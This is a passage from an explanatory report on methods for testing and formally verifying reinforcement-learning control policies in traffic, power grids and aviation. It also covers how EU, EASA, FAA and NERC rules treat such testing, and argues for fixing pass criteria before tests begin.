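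To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 starting conditions for the car, or 10,000 for the robot, and runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it draws conditions from their normal distribution and keeps each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root minimises the estimate's random error if the predictor is accurate.

This selection makes difficult conditions too common in the tests, so each failure gets an importance weight that corrects for it. If $p(x)$ is how often a condition occurs normally and $q(x)$ how often it occurs in the tests, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

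$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1 percent of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on 4 percent of those and never on the others. The true crash rate is 0.04 percent, so 1,000 random tests would probably find no crash. If half of the tests use hairpin tracks, the tester can expect 20 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and the estimate is 20 × 0.02 / 1,000, which is again 0.04 percent.

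The weights keep the estimate unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions) as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. A single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the car also crashes on 0.1 percent of the ordinary tracks, so the true rate is 0.14 percent. There is a 61 percent chance that the 500 tests on ordinary tracks will include none of those crashes, and the tester would then probably report about 0.04 percent.

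The savings were large in both simulations:

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing (median of five policies) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor (median of five policies) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the number of episodes needed for 95 percent of estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true rate. The predictor helped far more with finding one failure than with estimating the rate, because an estimate must account for every kind of failure. With the predictor's training time included, finding a failure was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the robot.

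Random testing could also give a false sense of safety. Testers who ran the humanoid policy for as many episodes as its training took would still have had more than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failure. The paper's appendix overstates this problem by putting the chance of seeing no failure in $2/p$ episodes, where $p$ is the probability of failure per episode, above 50 percent. Its formula yields $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5 percent.

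The researchers then compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions against each other. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked using random testing. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

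The method depends on the finished policy failing in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. This held in both simulations but may not elsewhere. After Kang and colleagues retrained a walking robot on crashes found by MDPFuzz, most of its failures in a fixed set of tests were new. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the directed tests, which at worst doubles the work. A road authority would also need to know how often each traffic condition occurs, or the weights would be wrong.

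### From an estimate to a decision

Someone has to choose a maximum acceptable failure rate before an estimated rate can be used to decide whether to deploy a policy. Two methods published in 2026 include such a limit, but their developers tested both only in simulators.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a buyer who can't inspect the weights or training of a supplier's policy. An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if it exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't pass by stopping early to avoid violations. The buyer runs 10,000 independent episodes under each set of conditions, then calculates an upper limit on the failure rate with 90 percent confidence, using the Clopper-Pearson method, which is based on exact binomial probabilities. The policy passes if this limit is at most 5 percent.

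The researchers trained 12 policies, using four algorithms on three tasks. A four-legged robot had to walk without exceeding a speed limit, and a car and a simpler robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Only two policies passed without added noise. These are five of the results (TRPO is a training algorithm related to PPO):

| Policy | Task failures | Safety violations | Either | Upper limit | Result |
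|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Four-legged robot, TRPO with safety penalty | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car, PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO with safety penalty | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Simple robot, TRPO with safety penalty | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

The first and third policies would have looked good to a buyer who checked only whether they completed the task. The fourth failed because GS and colleagues made the limit stricter to account for testing nine noise settings. Without that correction, its upper limit would have been about 4.9 percent, and it would have passed.

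The simple robot that passed still met the limit when the researchers disturbed its actions, failing about 3 percent of the time. Small bounded disturbances to its sensor readings also made no real difference. But at a sensor noise setting of 0.05, its failure rate rose to 25 percent with uniform noise and 39 percent with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. A buyer would learn that this robot needs good sensors more than precise motors.

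The result also depends on how the buyer defines a violation. The researchers trained the safety-penalty policies to keep their safety cost below 25, but allowed 100 in the test. When they used 25 in the test for the four-legged robot under small bounded disturbances, its average upper limit rose from 3 to 80 percent. CORE-RL also computes a guaranteed minimum for the average reward, but it is too low to be of much use. For the simple robot, the guaranteed minimum was −278, while the actual average was 21.7.

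Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, add a third possible decision, which is to abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge. The operator first writes a "deployment contract", a stated mix of normal and stressful conditions, and calls a policy unsafe if it fails in more than 5 percent of scenarios drawn from that mix. The method then works in three steps:

1. Simulate the policy mainly near the boundary between the conditions it handles and those it doesn't.
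2. Feed a summary of the results to a network that gives a risk score $\hat{p}$ between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the policy is more likely to be unsafe.
3. Add a safety margin $q$, based on how badly the network underestimated the risk of 500 other policies with known results.

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{deploy} & \text{if } \hat{p} + q \le 0.05 \\ \text{do not deploy} & \text{if } \hat{p} > 0.05 \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

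Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant. Of the policies it approved, 4.4 percent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best of the other methods. The method gave a definite yes or no for 88.6 percent of policies. The boundary search took 152 simulated runs per policy, about half as many as two of the earlier methods needed.

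The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It ensures only that the chance of a policy being both approved and unsafe is at most 10 percent. If only 10 percent of the candidates were unsafe, a rule that approved every policy would satisfy the guarantee. If the method approved only one candidate in five, up to half of the approved policies could be unsafe.

The guarantee also requires the new policy to resemble a random draw from the same pool as the 500 others. A policy that a team has revised repeatedly to pass the test doesn't meet this condition. Training 500 comparison policies for Interstate 24 would take 260 days on one desktop computer, at 12.5 hours each.

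Jang and colleagues measured what happens when the assumptions fail, which few papers do. When real conditions differed from the contract by 10 percent, the share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent. With a 30 percent difference, it reached 19.4 percent, and repeated recalibration brought it down to 9.2 percent. When the data were correlated over time, the share was 8.2 percent, and a correction lowered it to 6.1 percent. They recommend combining the method with an open-loop trial, like the one on Interstate 24.

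### Proofs about a single decision

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no number of test runs can. Its best-known example among control networks is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system on which Mazouni and colleagues tried MDPFuzz. ACAS Xu advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn. Engineers used dynamic programming, not trial-and-error training, to calculate the best advice for every combination of positions and speeds in a probabilistic model, working backwards from the end of an encounter. The resulting tables needed too much memory for the aircraft's computers, so the engineers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them.

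Each network has the same form as a small learned policy. It takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. But a tester can use the original tables to look up what the network should have advised, and a policy trained by trial and error has no such reference.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. For example, they proved that when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "no turn needed" for any combination of distance, angle and speeds within a stated range.

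The proof is possible because each unit in these networks either outputs zero or passes on its input unchanged. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which a computer can analyse exactly. But 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of states. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property and checks both states of a unit only when it has to. Engineers can examine any violation it finds, and if it rules out every possibility, the property is proved.

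Marzari and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Many newer tools calculate limits on the outputs instead of searching for an exact answer. For the speed sign, such a tool might show that over a range of traffic conditions, the score for 30 mph stays above 0.6 and all other scores stay below 0.5. The sign must then show 30 throughout that range. If the limits overlap, the tool splits the range into smaller parts and tries again, which can also take exponentially long.

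The Interstate 24 policy looks like a good candidate for this kind of proof, because it also has only five inputs. One natural property to prove is that it chooses 30 mph whenever traffic at the sign is moving at 35 mph or less. The reward penalised violations of this rule during training, but that doesn't guarantee that the network learned the rule.

### Why safe decisions don't prove a safe encounter

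A network could satisfy the collision-avoidance property and still cause a crash. If it alternated between advising left and right turns, it would never advise "no turn needed", but the drone would fly almost straight into the other aircraft.

Proving that whole encounters are safe requires a model of how both aircraft move and respond, in addition to the network. The tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates every state the aircraft could reach in the next step, and repeats this until the encounter ends. The calculated sets are usually a little too large, and the excess builds up. If each step made the set 10 percent wider than necessary, after 50 steps it would be about 117 times as wide as it should be. The set would then include collisions that could never happen, and the proof would fail even for a safe network.

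Only three of the current methods that Marzari and colleagues tabulate cover more than one step, and two of those give probabilities instead of proofs. They found no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step methods. Their own comparison uses fairly simple networks with a fixed list of actions and tests single decisions under sensor noise. Many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ much more on policies trained by reinforcement learning, so good results on ACAS Xu may not carry over to those policies.

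Locating every unsafe input is harder still. For a small collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method took 0.3 seconds and covered 90.5 percent of the unsafe region, with a small error. On CartPole, the approximate methods covered only 75 to 77 percent. Engineers could use the regions these methods find to decide where to retrain the network or add a guard, but they couldn't treat the rest of the inputs as safe.

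Proving the absence of failures is still largely an open problem for policies with memory and for groups of policies that act together. For example, a proof about one sign on Interstate 24 wouldn't cover the combined effect of 67 signs on the same traffic.

### Checking only the decisions that matter

If engineers have a model of the whole environment with a limited number of states, they can prove safety over complete episodes without examining every decision. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called importance-driven testing, which calculates an upper and a lower limit on the probability of staying safe from each state. In states where the policy has not yet been checked, the upper limit assumes it makes the safest possible choice, and the lower limit assumes it makes the most dangerous one.

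The method then ranks states by how much the next action matters. Suppose the highway car is close behind a slow truck. If it brakes, it can stay safe with probability 0.99, but if it holds its speed, that falls to 0.20. The importance of this state is the difference, 0.79. The importance is zero on an empty road, where every action leaves the car equally safe, and also once a crash is certain.

The tester checks which action the policy chooses in each of the most important states, removes the other actions from the model, and recalculates the limits. A state counts as safe once its lower limit reaches the required probability, and as unsafe once its upper limit falls below it. A low result in one state also makes the states leading up to it more important, so the search works backwards from a danger to the decisions that cause it.

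In a small grid world with slippery tiles around a pool of lava, the model had 196 states. After checking 33 decisions, the method had proved the policy safe when starting from 145 states and unsafe from the other 51. Checking in random order meant checking nearly all 196 decisions.

The second experiment tested policies for flying a drone between buildings in wind, using a model with 25,517 states. Other researchers had computed these policies with formal methods designed to make them safe. The tests still found avoidable unsafe behaviour at the two highest noise levels, in 15 states at one and 775 at the other. In one comparison, choosing states by importance cut the total time from about 30 minutes to less than five.

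For a skiing video game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the result is no longer a proof. If a group contains one dangerous state and the tester doesn't sample it, the method marks the whole group as safe.

The full method needs a model that lists every state and the probability of every transition, which rules out most detailed simulators. Even one junction is too large if the model counts up to ten vehicles in each of ten lanes, since that gives about 26 billion combinations before including the signals. Recording each queue only as short, medium or long reduces this to 59,049, which is few enough to check, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the coarse model predicts real queues.

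## Rules on testing, and the argument for an adequacy requirement

A road authority can estimate how often a policy fails, or prove that it never makes a particular mistake, but somebody still has to decide what result is good enough. From December 2027, European law will leave most of that decision to developers. Aviation authorities are still writing guidance on reinforcement learning. In the United States, the closest rules for grids and roads predate learned policies and fit them poorly.

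### The EU's duty to test against a threshold

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*) places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. Under Article 9, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must test it before it enters service. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and appropriate to the system's purpose.

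This is close to an adequacy requirement, because a provider may not pick the pass mark after seeing the results. But the article sets no pass mark of its own and no minimum number or variety of tests. Suppose a provider declares that at most 1 percent of simulated rush hours at a junction may include a wait of over five minutes. If it simulates ten rush hours and none includes such a wait, the observed rate is zero, but the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is 26 percent. Article 9 doesn't specify a confidence level, so the provider could present the ten runs as a pass. An authority could object that ten runs are not appropriate to the purpose, but it would have to argue this case by case.

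A technical standard could fill this gap. The Act presumes that a provider who follows an official European ("harmonised") standard meets the duties the standard covers. If such a standard required a 95 percent upper limit instead of an observed rate, most providers would probably adopt it.

The provider also assesses its own system. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two routes to high-risk status. AI in a regulated product, such as a machine, is high-risk if the product already needs an assessment by an outside body. AI for roads and grids is high-risk because of its use, and under Article 43 its provider carries out the assessment internally. One company can therefore choose the metric, set the threshold, run the tests and declare that the system passed.

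None of this applies yet. The duties for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the substance of the duties is otherwise unchanged. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Whether retraining counts as a significant change will matter a great deal, because retraining can alter a policy's behaviour in every situation without changing the code.

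### Which road and grid systems count as high-risk

The duty to test depends on whether a system is a "safety component". European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft guidance, gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Use of the AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | High-risk |
| Gives some road users priority at signals | High-risk |
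| Analyses traffic flow but changes nothing directly | Not high-risk |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Warns a control centre of a likely outage | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | Not high-risk |

For traffic, the boundary of the high-risk category is fairly clear. A learned signal controller like the one tested in Lemgo is high-risk, and a European version of the Interstate 24 speed limit policy probably would be too, because it also changes what drivers do.

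The electricity examples are much harder to apply because the two anomaly detectors in the table look almost identical, and each supports a person who makes the decision. The Commission's reasoning is also inconsistent. It classes a system that spots heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, while describing it as an extra that bridge management doesn't need. Yet it classes the traffic-flow analyser as not high-risk, partly because traffic can function without it. In the Act itself, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. The fact that infrastructure can function without a system therefore can't be a good reason for leaving that system out.

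A tool like AINETUS, which suggests switching actions to grid operators, could be classified either way. Its provider could compare it to the outage warning, which the Commission excludes because the warning only adds to the operator's options. A regulator could reply that AINETUS supports decisions about grid stability. If the provider wins, the legal safeguard will be the operator's approval, and nobody has measured how often operators reject bad advice.

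The Commission gives no example of a policy that switches power lines without approval, though a mistake by such a policy could do the most damage. The Act's definition of a safety component seems to cover this kind of policy, because it includes parts whose failure endangers people. A provider might still argue that the policy is not a safety component because it runs the grid rather than protecting it. Including such a policy as an example in the final guidelines would settle the question.

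### Drones come under aviation law

The Act's testing duty applies only indirectly to drones covered by the EU's main aviation regulation. Article 108 requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to turn those requirements into aviation rules, a task it describes in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The Act excludes purely military systems, so it would not have applied to the learned agent that flew a Gripen fighter over the Baltic.

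EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They cover supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace reports that reinforcement learning will be covered later. The proposal is also limited to systems that assist people or work alongside them. It therefore excludes a drone trained by reinforcement learning that flies with nobody able to step in, both because of how the drone was trained and because it flies without human oversight. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 EASA had not yet responded to the public comments or published a second proposal for individual areas of aviation.

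EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to its guidance in June, in a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI. The draft also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It is an early step towards rules and is not binding. The personal blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. Developers would instead define the conditions in which the system may operate and manage the remaining uncertainty.

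For a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed questions that a regulator could ask a developer. One is whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. A developer could answer yes after one test of each. Another is how the developer selected and labelled the training data. A policy trained by trial and error has no labelled data, so the regulator would need to ask about the simulator, the reward, and the situations the policy encountered in training.

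The industry standard for learned systems in aircraft is further behind on reinforcement learning. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing it jointly. According to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service, and only functions no more critical than level C on aviation's scale from A to E. The two bodies have left reinforcement learning for the second issue. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026 to the end of that year. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target date for a report on what the standard would need to add for reinforcement learning.

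Limiting a standard by training method also leaves a gap. A developer could train a policy by trial and error, record its choices, and train a second network to imitate them. The second network would use supervised learning, like the networks in ACAS Xu, but its labels would include the first policy's mistakes.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. In it, the FAA finds existing software guidance inadequate for learned systems, because engineers can't trace a network's weights back to requirements. The FAA does not single out reinforcement learning, but it distinguishes systems that stay fixed in service from those that keep learning. Each new version of a fixed system needs its own safety assurance. On Interstate 24, that principle would have required a new assessment for each release that changed the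 policy.

For now, the FAA handles projects one at a time and agrees criteria with each company. It expected that methods for highly critical learned systems might be ready between 2027 and 2029. For small drones, the roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate even for functions whose failure could cause a loss of control. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network with frozen weights can meet every level D objective, so a learned policy for a small drone might satisfy the current software standard without anyone measuring how well the tests covered its behaviour. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project, recommends new standards and certification processes made for AI.

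### American grids and roads

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada. Its standard PRC-012 governs remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator or reconfiguring lines. Owners must submit a new scheme for review before switching it on, and must test most schemes at least once every six years.

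This is a poor fit for a policy that switches lines by itself, though it is a natural starting point. A conventional scheme has a short list of triggers, and a test can confirm that each one produces the designed response. A learned policy responds to every state of the grid, and no document lists the designed responses. A test could confirm that the switches carry out the policy's commands without showing whether those commands were good.

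*CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, by Wills, summarises voluntary principles from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for AI in the systems that run physical equipment. The principles start with understanding AI and considering its use, and are so broad that they leave the choice of tests to the plant.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) adopted an AI policy in August, but it governs how the department's own staff use AI and doesn't cover Tennessee's speed limit controller. The national manual on road signs does constrain the controller, by limiting the change in speed limit from one sign to the next to 10 mph, but that rule doesn't settle how much testing the controller needs.

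### The argument for fixing a criterion in advance

The case for a stronger rule has four premises:

1. Failures of learned policies in these sectors can be very costly.
2. Average scores and short trials miss many rare failures.
3. Searches before deployment find some of those failures cheaply.
4. A criterion set in advance stops developers from ending the tests when the results suit them.

The conclusion is that a safety-critical policy should not enter service until its tests have met a criterion that somebody fixed before testing began.

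How much the cost of failure supports this depends on the system. If a policy runs $N$ episodes a year, testing and repair cut its failure rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and a failure costs $L$ on average, the expected saving per year is

$$N\,(p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

Suppose a power grid policy runs 365 one-day episodes a year, and testing cuts its failure rate from one in 1,000 episodes to one in 10,000. If each failure costs $10 million, the improvement saves about $3.3 million a year, which would pay for a lot of simulation. For a policy that flies a $500 research drone in a closed arena, the same improvement saves about $164 a year. The argument for an adequacy requirement therefore supports one for safety-critical systems but gives no reason to extend it to racing drones.

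There is strong evidence, much of it arithmetic, that short trials miss rare failures. The signal trial in Chattanooga lasted eight hours, so a fault that appears on average once in 360 hours would have had about a 2 percent chance of appearing. Average reward can also hide crashes, as it did with the highway car.

The premise about searches holds only for some of them. DeepMind's failure predictor made crashes far easier to find, but fuzzers did not beat random testing on the moon-landing task, and neither result comes from traffic signals or power grids. A search takes little effort where a good simulator already exists, but building one for a particular city or grid may take far more work than the search itself.

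A policy that fails too often is much more likely to pass a test if the developer can choose when to stop. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent failure rate and the policy really fails in 2 percent of episodes. If the developer has to run exactly 1,000 episodes, the observed rate will be 1 percent or lower about once in 100 attempts. If the developer may stop at any point after the first 100 episodes, the chance is at least 40 percent, because that is the chance of seeing at most one failure in the first 100. This bias can also arise without cheating when a team tests until it is satisfied, as the Interstate 24 team did in its open-loop trial.

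A developer can fix a criterion in advance without fixing the number of tests. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, which let a tester stop early under preset rules that keep the chance of a wrong decision within a stated limit.

These premises make a good case for fixing some criterion, but a given criterion is worth imposing only if it measures something connected with failures in use and prevents more harm than it causes through cost and delay. Most of the objections concern one of these two conditions.

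### Whether a pass means anything

No one has shown that any adequacy measure predicts how often a policy will fail in service. A law that required a 90 percent mutation score, for example, would impose a large cost for an unknown benefit, and might persuade buyers that a dangerous policy was safe. The FAA also doubts that any single type of evidence can suit every application of AI.

The objection is convincing against a universal pass mark for coverage or mutation scores. It is weaker against an upper limit on the failure rate, which can be calculated if the test conditions match real use. A regulator could require that limit and ask developers to report their scores on the unproven measures without setting a pass mark. Comparing those scores with later failures would show whether any of the measures deserves one.

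Simulators also have errors that nobody has fully identified, so a limit that holds in simulation may not hold on the road. An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate policies are unsafe in real use, and a simulated test rejects 70 of them but also rejects 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 840 policies that pass, 30 are unsafe, which reduces the unsafe share from 10 to 3.6 percent. That is still far from showing a failure rate of one in a million. A sensible requirement would also call for evidence of how well the simulator matches reality, such as the Delft racing team's comparison of simulated and real flights.

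### Guards and gradual launches as alternatives

Some engineers would rather put effort into a runtime guard than into testing, because a guard limits the harm whatever the policy does. They have a good case when the guard fully covers a hazard. Testing whether the Interstate 24 network follows the 10 mph rule, for example, adds little because the mask enforces that rule. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools used by aviation companies. A tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

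The FAA's roadmap raises a question about guards that hand control to a backup system. If the backup can guarantee safety, why isn't it the primary system? A drone's backup may be unsuitable as the primary system because it lands at once, which is fairly safe but leaves parcels undelivered. A grid may have no safe backup, as the overloads under Malik's shield showed. A requirement should therefore apply to the policy and guard together.

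A gradual launch shows how real drivers, pilots and operators respond, an advantage no simulator can match. The FAA favours this approach and wants companies to gain experience with low-risk uses first. But a gradual launch is also a test, and somebody has to decide when to expand it. Suppose a city runs a policy at one junction for 30 days without a serious problem. The upper limit on the share of bad days is then 9.5 percent. If the city installs the policy at 100 similar junctions, that record is compatible with nine or ten of them having a bad day at any one time.

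The people at the first junction also bear the risk of whatever the earlier tests missed. That risk may be acceptable for a speed limit sign, which drivers can ignore, but it is harder to defend on a transmission grid, where one bad switching action can affect a whole region. Gradual launches work best as a stage after simulated and open-loop tests, with a limit for each stage that the operator sets beforehand.

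### Gaming and double standards

Developers will work towards any fixed metric, which may then stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Retraining on old tests can have this effect without bad intent, as an experiment by He and colleagues showed. Keeping the test cases secret would help. A regulator could publish the pass mark and the mix of conditions, and have an independent laboratory draw new starting states for each submission. The regulator would also need to count repeat submissions, because they raise the chance of a lucky pass.

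Secret tests don't help if the developer chooses easy conditions or a lenient definition of failure. A drone company could declare a calm inland site as its intended use, pass honestly, and then sell the drone for use on a windy coast. Approval should therefore apply only in the declared conditions, and someone other than the developer should agree to the definition of failure. The AI Act's internal assessment is weak here because the provider makes these choices and also judges the result.

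The complaint about double standards is the hardest to dismiss, because a demanding test for learned policies alone can keep a worse controller in use. On Interstate 24, the learned policy gave more of the required warnings than the old written rules. If a new requirement had kept those rules in place for another year, about 140 more of every 1,000 slowdowns that called for a warning would have gone without one.

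Engineers can't read or correct a network's responses one at a time, as they can with written rules, and that is a reason to ask for more evidence about a network. Conventional aviation software also has to meet strict coverage rules, so the complaint applies mainly to roads. These differences justify checking controllers in different ways, but not accepting more missed warnings from one kind than from another.

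A fairer rule would require the existing controller to take the same tests and the learned policy to do at least as well, with a fixed limit on the worst outcomes for both. EASA's draft goes partway toward this. According to the blog summary, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could have its required level of assurance lowered by one step, except for the most catastrophic failures.
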